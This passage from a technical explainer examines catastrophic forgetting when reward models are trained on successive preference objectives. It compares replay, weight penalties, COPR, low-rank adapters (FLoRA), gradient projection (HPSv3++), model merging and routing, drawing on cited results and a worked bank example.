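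| Dataset | First objective, then second | After first stage | After second stage | Trained on second objective only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 38.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 41.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 45.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 51.4 |
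| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4 | 84.1 | 84.3 |

Five of the eight runs lost between 5.6 and 10.7 points of accuracy on the first objective. These losses are serious because the reward models started at only 66% or 67%, and a model with no preference would score 50%. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed about two thirds of the accuracy gained from helpfulness training.

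The UltraFeedback objectives are nearly interchangeable. Training on honesty alone gave 85.8% accuracy on instruction-following, slightly more than training on instruction-following itself. Training on a second objective therefore works like additional training on the first.

Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF was preserved for a different reason. Many of its pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, and the average margin after the first stage was 14.1, compared with 0.9 for harmlessness on HH-RLHF. Helpfulness training then raised the average margin to 16.9, but even a large decrease would have left most of these pairs in the right order. When harmlessness was trained second instead, helpfulness on the same dataset fell by 9.9 points, so the order of training can determine which preference is preserved.

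The average margin can be misleading in such cases. Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF lost those 9.9 points even though its average margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, presumably because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. In the HH-RLHF run with the greatest loss, Bhandari and colleagues measured margins with the policy's average log-probability per token and found that 39% of the helpfulness pairs gained margin during harmlessness training. The biggest losses were among the quarter of pairs that the model had been most confident about.

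*BAPO* (2024) similarly reports that the amount a model forgets depends on which preference it learns. It used direct preference optimisation to train a small Microsoft model on various styles and on some of Cheng and colleagues' domains. The model lost much more of its knowledge of the humanities when it learned to be concise than when it learned to be friendly.

### Near-perpendicular gradients

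To find out why the first objective suffered, Bhandari and colleagues compared gradients during the second stage. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two objectives' losses, and $\theta$ the angle between them. A small training step on B changes the loss on A by

$$-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B=-\eta\,\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert\cos\theta .$$

A cosine near −1 between the gradients of the old and new objectives would mean that every improvement on the new objective undoes progress on the old one. In the example with two weights, the cosine is −0.71. Across the eight runs, the average cosines were between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular on average.

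The cosine of −0.007 between the two gradients counts against direct conflict as the main cause. If the gradients are equally long, reducing the new loss by 1 raises the old loss by only 0.007. In the run where helpfulness fell most, the harmlessness margin rose by 0.97 while the helpfulness margin fell by 0.50, a much larger loss relative to the gain. With a linear reward on fixed features, perpendicular gradients would cause no forgetting. Something else must therefore have changed during training, and drifting features are an obvious candidate. Bhandari and colleagues also suggest differences in signal strength and the lack of old examples. They call the evidence suggestive rather than causal because they measured only the adapter's gradients and used one fixed batch of old pairs.

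The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure also failed to detect agreement. The UltraFeedback objectives clearly help each other, so their gradients should point in similar directions, but the cosines between them were +0.004 and −0.001. Noise may explain this. A gradient from a small batch is the true gradient plus a random part, and in 84 million dimensions the random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true gradients. If the random part is $k$ times as long as the true gradient in both batches, the measured cosine is roughly the true one divided by $1+k^2$. With $k=5$, a true cosine of −0.18 would appear as −0.007.

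A second check, on the direction in which the adapter's weights moved, adds little. The second stage moved them almost perpendicularly to their position after the first stage, but almost any update would have done so because that position was mostly random. The adapter's weight vector had a length of 48.8 to 49.4 in every run, and the standard random starting values for an adapter of this shape already give a length of about 48.9.

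The helpfulness and harmlessness preferences in HH-RLHF seem to conflict to some extent. Training on harmlessness alone brought accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, well below the 50% expected by chance, and training on helpfulness alone brought accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1%. The study didn't train on both together, so it's unclear whether one reward could satisfy both objectives.

### Why results for policies may not carry over

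Researchers have studied forgetting much more closely in policies than in reward models, and several found that reinforcement learning causes less of it than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuned models that performed equally well on the new task.

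Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the policy moves, measured by the KL divergence between the original and the new policy on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small test with images. Reinforcement learning moves the policy less because it trains on answers the policy already writes and makes the good ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the policy towards answers it would never have written. In the image test, the network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many ways of labelling were equally correct. When supervised training used the correct labelling closest to the network's original behaviour, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

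The explanation for why supervised methods forget more depends on having many correct outputs to choose from, so it doesn't apply to an explicit reward model, even though that model also learns from fixed labels by a supervised loss. For each pair, the reward model outputs one probability, and the labels determine what that probability should be. In the two-weight example, $(1,-2)$ and $(4,-2)$ give exactly the same probabilities on task B, and both have moved about 1.0 nat from the original model on those pairs. The divergence on task B therefore can't distinguish the model that reversed its preferences on task A from the one that kept them.

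Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection for policies in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They prove that the divergence on the old task's inputs limits how much a policy can forget, and argue that the divergence on new inputs is a useful guide only if the old and new inputs are similar. They also found considerable forgetting when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on five recent reasoning tasks in turn.

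| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO (reinforcement learning) | 70.1% | 55.9% |

Reinforcement learning lost less than supervised fine-tuning, but it still lost 11 to 14 points. After all five tasks, the model trained with plain GRPO scored 15.3% on navigation, compared with 20.8% before any training. The KL penalty helped in this case, but Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit across three model sizes.

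Results differ in other settings. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on later reasoning tasks improved performance on earlier ones on average. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot policies forgot little when reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and a LoRA adapter were combined, but removing any one of the three brought back catastrophic forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues also used an adapter, so updating all the weights might have caused more forgetting in their models.

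These findings apply most directly to generative reward models trained by reinforcement learning. Such a model can reach the same verdict through many critiques, so training can favour the ones closest to what it already writes. A scalar reward model produces no critiques to choose among, and the only way to measure how much it forgets is to test it on its old preference pairs before and after fine-tuning.

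## Methods for learning new preferences while keeping old ones

In the example with card and mortgage questions, the model forgot because training on mortgage pairs can't change its quality weight. With weights $(q,l)$ for quality and length, the margins are $q+l$ on card pairs and $-l$ on mortgage pairs, so they add up to $q$. While $q$ stays at 1, a larger margin on one task means a smaller margin on the other. To reach a margin of 2 on both, a method has to raise $q$ to 4.

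### Replay

*Replay* raises the quality weight by mixing pairs from earlier tasks into training on the new one. If a share $p$ of the training pairs is old, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}.$$

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting in language models. Replay is simple and uses the original human labels, so other methods should have to outperform it.

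The share of old pairs greatly affects how much the model forgets. Suppose the bank's reward model starts mortgage training at $(1,1)$ and takes small steps. If half the pairs are card pairs, the card margin dips from 2 to about 1.3, then recovers as the quality weight rises. If only 5% are card pairs, the card margin is about −0.7 by the time the mortgage margin reaches 2, slightly better than the −1 without replay. Further training would repair this, but a developer who stops there would not see the recovery.

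A larger share of old pairs requires more computation. Training on $N$ new pairs with an old share of $p$ means processing $N/(1-p)$ pairs in total, which is about $1.05N$ at 5% and $2N$ at 50%. *Finetune Once* (2025) describes data mixing as the best balance between general and specialist performance, but notes that the right ratio depends on the domain and takes repeated trials to find.

Most measurements come from language models trained to predict text. In *Data Mixing Agent* (2025), training only on a new field lowered performance on general benchmarks by an average of 11.96%. Compared with training on new data alone, a learned mixture of old and new data improved performance on the old field by 11.99% and reduced it on the new one by only 0.57%. Replaying old data may even help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a finding by Kotha and Liang (2026) that replaying general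 pretraining data made learning a target task up to 2.06 times as data-efficient.

### When the old pairs are gone

A developer who downloads a public reward model may not get its training data, and a bank may have to delete customers' conversations. Luo and colleagues cite privacy and efficiency as reasons why old data is often unavailable.

When the original training data is unavailable, one substitute is to reconstruct something like it. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) does this for a chat model, mixing 83% reconstructed general data with 17% medical questions. This mixture preserved general ability better than mixtures with public datasets.

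A reward model can also serve as a substitute, because it can label new pairs itself. The bank could keep a frozen copy of the card model, collect pairs of answers to public questions about cards, and train the updated model to match the copy's margins. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (2024) uses a similar idea to protect a policy from forgetting. When the true reward for an old objective is no longer available, a learned reward model replaces it, so the agent can keep practising that objective. On four benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by 171% on hypervolume, a measure of how well a set of policies covers the possible trade-offs between objectives.

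Labels from an old reward model also preserve its mistakes. The card model, with weights $(1,1)$, prefers the longer of two equally good answers. If the reconstructed data include many such pairs, its labels will train the updated model to prefer longer answers, which is the mistake the mortgage labels are meant to correct. Real card pairs don't have this problem, because their longer answers were also better.

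### Why penalties on new inputs can fail

A developer without old data might instead penalise the model for changing. An old pair keeps its ranking as long as its margin falls by less than the original margin, so only changes on old pairs matter for keeping the old preference. A penalty computed on mortgage pairs limits only changes in the length weight, which has to change for the model to learn the new preference. A strong penalty therefore protects the card preference by preventing the model from learning the mortgage one. The language-modelling loss described earlier has a similar limitation when developers compute it on new answers.

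For policies, Luo and colleagues express this as the limit on forgetting mentioned earlier. Let $B$ be the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same old prompt, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ the average divergence per token between the old and new policies, measured on answers the old policy writes to old prompts. Then

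$$|\text{change in average reward on the old task}|\ \le\ B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}.$$

Even this measurement on old prompts gives only a loose bound on the change in average reward. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a change of at most 0.1 only if the divergence averages at most 0.00002 nats per token.

Another option is to penalise changes in the weights that mattered for the old task. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC, 2017) estimates each weight's importance from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in the weights. For the card pairs, the full Fisher matrix gives a penalty proportional to $(\Delta q+\Delta l)^2$, which is zero if the weight on quality rises by as much as the weight on length falls. A strong enough penalty would therefore lead to $(4,-2)$.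 But a model with 7 billion weights has a Fisher matrix with 49 quintillion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. The penalty becomes proportional to $(\Delta q)^2+(\Delta l)^2$, which holds each weight in place separately and no longer pushes the quality weight up.

Luo and colleagues propose a version that uses fewer computing resources, called CPO. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most, and in later tasks it penalises the absolute size of any change to them. Their 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 67.3% after five tasks, compared with 55.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Marking weights at random gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The main comparison doesn't include replay, and the same benefit has not yet been shown in a reward model.

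### COPR: a penalty on saved examples

If a developer can keep a few old examples, they can measure how much the model's behavior changes on them. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) does this for a policy that learns directly from preferences. For each saved prompt, it stores target probabilities for the ranked responses relative to one another. While the policy learns a new task, a penalty keeps its relative probabilities close to the stored ones, and the penalty's weight grows when the probabilities drift beyond a set limit.

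Llama-7B was trained first to answer questions, then to summarise Reddit posts, and then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A separate preference model scored its performance on each task from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average score after all three tasks |
|---|---|
| Retraining with RLHF on all data | 0.786 |
| COPR | 0.778 |
| Direct preference optimisation with 5% replay | 0.758 |
| COPR with plain replay in place of its penalty | 0.752 |
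| COPR without its penalty | 0.712 |

Plain replay recovered 0.040 of the 0.066 that the penalty contributed, so most of the benefit came from having old examples at all.

The comparison also includes CPPO, which updates a reward model from task to task and penalises changes to the weights that most affect its output. CPPO's policy scored 0.742, and Zhang and colleagues describe the reward model as a significant bottleneck. This is one of the few signs of how well a weight penalty works in a language reward model, but the score also depends on how CPPO trains the policy.

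### Low-rank adapters: FLoRA

An adapter freezes the old weights and adds a small trainable correction. *FLoRA* tests this on robots, where a developer may have only a few hundred new comparisons. In its opening example, a simulated robot arm has learned to close a drawer, and a user wants it to approach from the right. The researchers generated 200 synthetic preferences for this style and fine-tuned the whole reward model on them.

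The new reward model's scores deteriorated over a large part of the possible situations and actions. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side but no longer learned to close the drawer, and might push the table from the right instead. The researchers call this *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

To avoid it, they freeze each hidden layer's original weight matrix $\psi_0$ and train two small matrices, $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$. For an input $c$ that combines the robot's state and action, the first layer computes

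$$h=\psi_0\,c+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\psi_B\psi_A\,c .$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $\psi_A$ and of columns in $\psi_B$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. $\psi_B$ starts at zero, so the reward model's scores are initially unchanged. The hidden layers are 256 units wide and the rank is 16, so a 256-by-256 layer has 65,536 weights and its adapter has 8,192.

The researchers compared FLoRA with fine-tuning the whole model, *co-training* on the old and new preferences together (a form of replay), and SURF, which adds cropped clips and labels from the reward model's own high-confidence predictions. They trained policies on the resulting reward models in six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. Each cell gives the return on the original task, then the return for the new style. Higher (or less negative) is better for both.

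| Task | New preferences | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 3,506 / −126 | 2,432 / −29 | 2,971 / −18 |
| Close a drawer | 400 | 4,622 / −3.9 | 4,203 / −1.0 | 3,663 / −3.0 | 3,412 / −10.7 |
| Press a button | 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 738 / −21 | 1,035 / −4.9 | 210 / −22 |
| Press a button | 400 | 1,825 / −4.4 | 1,941 / −13.4 | 1,638 / −11.9 | 1,290 / −7.4 |
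| Press a button behind a wall | 200 | 1,134 / −14 | 1,258 / −16 | 952 / −6.6 | 393 / −18 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 400 | 1,645 / −13.4 | 1,585 / −8.7 | 1,392 / −6.1 | 727 / −4.9 |
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 482 / 633 | 577 / 775 | 561 / 826 | 328 / 722 |
| Two-legged walker | 100 | 686 / 917 | 632 / 856 | 622 / 916 | 333 / 864 |
| Cheetah | 20 | 429 / −92 | 226 / −49 | 294 / −116 | 210 / −56 |
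| Cheetah | 50 | 450 / −41 | 450 / −38 | 386 / −25 | 319 / −45 |
| Four-legged walker | 50 | 166 / 861 | 146 / 863 | 123 / 860 | 99 / 806 |
| Four-legged walker | 100 | 191 / 870 | 187 / 873 | 131 / 867 | 118 / 844 |

FLoRA preserved the original task better than full fine-tuning in all 12 rows, and better than co-training in 11. It did less well at learning the new style, where co-training beat it in seven rows. With 200 drawer preferences, the case used to introduce the problem, FLoRA had the best return on the original task but learned the style much less well than fine-tuning. With 400 preferences, it beat fine-tuning on both measures.

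Co-training replays the old preferences, so it would be surprising if it were really worse than an adapter at preserving the old task. With 200 drawer preferences, it did even worse on the original task than fine-tuning without old data. Chance may explain some of this, because the reported variation with 200 preferences is between 581 and 1,012, as large as many of the differences. The returns also measure the trained policies, so they reflect random variation in reinforcement learning as well as forgetting in the reward model.

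Comparing the drawer reward functions directly avoids that second problem. The researchers used the EPIC distance, which ignores differences between rewards that don't affect which policy is best. The distance from the original reward was 0.216 for FLoRA, 0.257 for SURF, 0.311 for co-training and 0.327 for fine-tuning. But a reward model that had learned nothing new would have a distance of zero, so a low distance is good only if the model has also learned the new style.

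In physical tests, a four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. It succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts with FLoRA, 75% with SURF and 10% with fine-tuning. It nearly collided in 10% of attempts with FLoRA, 40% with SURF and 20% with fine-tuning. A robot arm pushed a real drawer further and more slowly with FLoRA than with the other two methods, but no method closed it completely.

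The test is somewhat easier than the bank's problem because its synthetic labels came from the sum of the original reward and the style reward, so the new comparisons also contained information about the old task. Mortgage pairs contain no information about how much quality matters on card questions. If the bank froze the weights $(1,1)$ and trained a correction on mortgage pairs alone, the correction would be $(0,-3)$ and the total would be $(1,-2)$, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

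An adapter limits how the scores can change, but it doesn't ensure that the old scores stay the same. The earlier experiments with successive objectives also used adapters, and most of the runs still forgot part of the first objective. Because the original weights are frozen, removing the adapter restores the old reward model exactly. A developer can also lower $\alpha$ to keep more of the original task and less of the new style, as *FLoRA* found in the cheetah task.

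### Gradient projection: HPSv3++

Gradient projection changes the direction of an update that would damage the old task. *HPSv3++* uses it to extend HPSv3, a reward model for generated images, to pictures from a newer generator. Each step computes a gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ on new pairs and a gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on old ones. If their inner product is positive, training uses $g_{\text{new}}$ unchanged. Otherwise it removes the conflicting part:

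$$g_{\text{proj}}=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}} .$$

In the bank's example, mortgage pairs push the weights in the direction $(0,-1)$ and card pairs in the direction $(1,1)$. The inner product is −1, so the projected direction is

$$(0,-1)-\frac{-1}{2}(1,1)=(0.5,\,-0.5).$$

Moving this way keeps the card margin at 2. The mortgage margin rises from −1 to 2 once the quality weight has risen by 3 and the length weight has fallen by 3. Training ends at $(4,-2)$, which satisfies both tasks.

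Projection needs old data, just as replay does. *HPSv3++* drew its reference batches from 285,000 old pairs. Projection also protects only along the gradient of the current old batch, and only for small steps. The gradients measured in those experiments on successive objectives were nearly perpendicular. In the run that forgot most, projection would have removed a component less than 1% as long as the new gradient, which could hardly have prevented the forgetting.

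HPSv3 needed updating partly because it became less able to tell a generator's images apart during reinforcement learning. The standard deviation of its scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as the images became more alike. For the finished HPSv3++ model, the standard deviation rose from 1.23 to 2.67, but its training rewards larger differences in scores, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the model judges images better.

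The table gives preference accuracy in per cent. The old test uses HPSv3's original data. The new tests cover judgments of which image looks better and which follows its prompt more closely.

| Model | Old test | New: appearance | New: following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original version | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3, moved to a newer base model | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| After training with projection | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
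| After a second stage of training | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

Training with projection raised accuracy on prompt following by 12.4 points and lowered it on the old test by 1.1 points. Some of the gain only recovered accuracy lost by changing the base model. Compared with the original HPSv3, accuracy was 6.5 points higher on prompt following and 0.2 points higher on appearance.

It's unclear how much projection helped preserve the old accuracy, because neither the ablations nor the appendix includes a model fine-tuned on the same new pairs without it. Ordinary fine-tuning might also have caused little forgetting, since training lasted one pass at a very low learning rate. The developers also discarded a human label when both HPSv3 and a second model disagreed with it, which removed some of the pairs most likely to overturn HPSv3's preferences.

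The 10-point rise on the old test in the second stage isn't evidence for projection either, because that stage froze most of the network and added a loss for ranking images from different generators. If the old test also compares different generators, this extra training could explain much of the rise.

### Merging weights

Merging averages the weights of trained models, as WARM does. If the bank averaged its reward models from before and after mortgage training, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-2)$, it would get $(1,-0.5)$. Merging requires no old data, and the resulting model ranks both kinds of pair correctly, but with margins of only 0.5. Since both original models have a quality weight of 1, no average of them can have larger margins on both tasks.

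Networks from separate pretraining runs generally can't be averaged, as noted earlier. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, help to explain this with a bound on the loss from averaging two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big)-\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2}\ \le\ \frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 .$$

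$L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to be close together, and the units in their layers still play corresponding roles.

DogeRM merges a reward model with a language model that specialises in maths or code. Lin and colleagues started with two descendants of LLaMA-2-7B and averaged their shared layers,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{specialist}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}},$$

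with $\lambda=0.35$. They kept the reward model's output layer. The method needs no preference pairs from the new domain for training, only a small set for choosing $\lambda$.

| Test | Reward model alone | Merged with MetaMath | Merged with MAmmoTH | Merged with a code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, maths | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench, code | 78.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
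| RewardBench, chat | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| School maths, best of 16 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 40.5 | – |

Merging the reward model with the maths models MetaMath and MAmmoTH raised its maths accuracy by 11.4 and 17 points, respectively, but lowered its accuracy by about 3 points on hard chat and 1 on safety. Hard chat and safety are poor tests of forgetting here because the reward model was below chance on both before merging.

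In RewardBench's maths pairs, a particular answer format always marks the correct solution, so these pairs also overstate the gain if the specialist detects that format. The improvement of about 5 points in choosing among 16 solutions to school maths problems is smaller but more convincing. Merging with the code model left accuracy in choosing among programs at 17.2%.

These results are from 2024, and Lin and colleagues didn't train any policies on the merged models. The specialist is better at maths but has learned no new human preferences, so merging with it suits a reward model that applies the right standard but lacks knowledge of the subject. Merging wouldn't make the bank's model favour the short answers that mortgage staff prefer.

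### Separate models and the routing problem

The bank could also leave the card model unchanged and train a second one for mortgages, so that training one can't overwrite what the other has learned. With adapters, the two can share one frozen base model, so each new domain adds little storage.

But something has to decide which model scores each question. Mistakes by this router can be costly, as the earlier experiment with fine-tuned domains suggests. The general reward model there scored 90.8% on one dataset, and the copy trained on the Normal domain scored 33.1%. If a router sent a random 10% of that dataset's pairs to the wrong copy, accuracy would fall to

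$$0.9\times90.8+0.1\times33.1\approx85.0\%.$$

Averaging all the reward models' scores would avoid having to choose one, but *RLAR* (2026) found that performance dropped significantly when the average included 50 models. It got better results by having a language model choose a reward model for each question, based on descriptions of the models. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) notes that running every model takes a lot of computation and that their disagreements add noise. It also criticises an earlier router, LASER, for choosing one reward model for a whole batch of prompts, since prompts in the same batch may need different models.

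Other designs put the router inside the network. *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (2024) includes a single reward model with several expert layers and a router that weights their outputs. It learns from all the datasets together, so adding a domain this way again calls for old data. *PMoL* (2024) uses adapters as the experts, in a policy rather than a reward model. With $K$ adapters $E_i$ and a frozen layer $W_0$, the output for input $x$ is

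$$h=W_0x+\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,E_i(x).$$

The router assigns weights that sum to 1 across the adapters and an "empty" expert that adds nothing. When no adapter suits the input, the router can give the empty expert most of the weight and rely on the pretrained model.

Scores from separate reward models are also harder to compare, because each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. The same model should therefore score all answers to a given prompt. If two groups of customers want different answers to the same question, the router needs the customer's group as an input.

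### Choosing a method

None of these studies compares replay with the alternatives on an explicit language reward model that learns from new human labels. A developer who still has the old pairs should therefore start with replay, and switch to another method only if it does better on both old and new test pairs using the same compute.

| Method | Old data needed | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
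| Replay | Labelled old pairs | More training pairs, and trials to find the right share | Strong for language models; mixed for robot reward models in *FLoRA* |
| Labels from the old reward model | None, if suitable unlabelled answers are available | Scoring those answers | Related method protects policies; untested here for updating a reward model |
| COPR's penalty | Some old examples with stored probabilities | Extra computation on those examples | Beat plain replay in a 7-billion-parameter policy |
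| CPO's weight penalty | None | Very little | Reduced forgetting in policies; no replay baseline in the main comparison |
| Low-rank adapter | None | Weaker learning of the new preference in some tasks | Beat fine-tuning at preserving robot tasks; language models with adapters still forgot |
| Gradient projection | Labelled old pairs at every step | A second gradient computation per step | Small loss on old image pairs, but no comparison with plain fine-tuning |
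| Merging with a specialist | A small validation set | Trying several values of $\lambda$ | Large gains in maths and small losses elsewhere for Lin and colleagues |
| Separate models or adapters | None for the models; old prompts help to train a router | Storage and routing errors | Old weights stay intact; results depend on the router |
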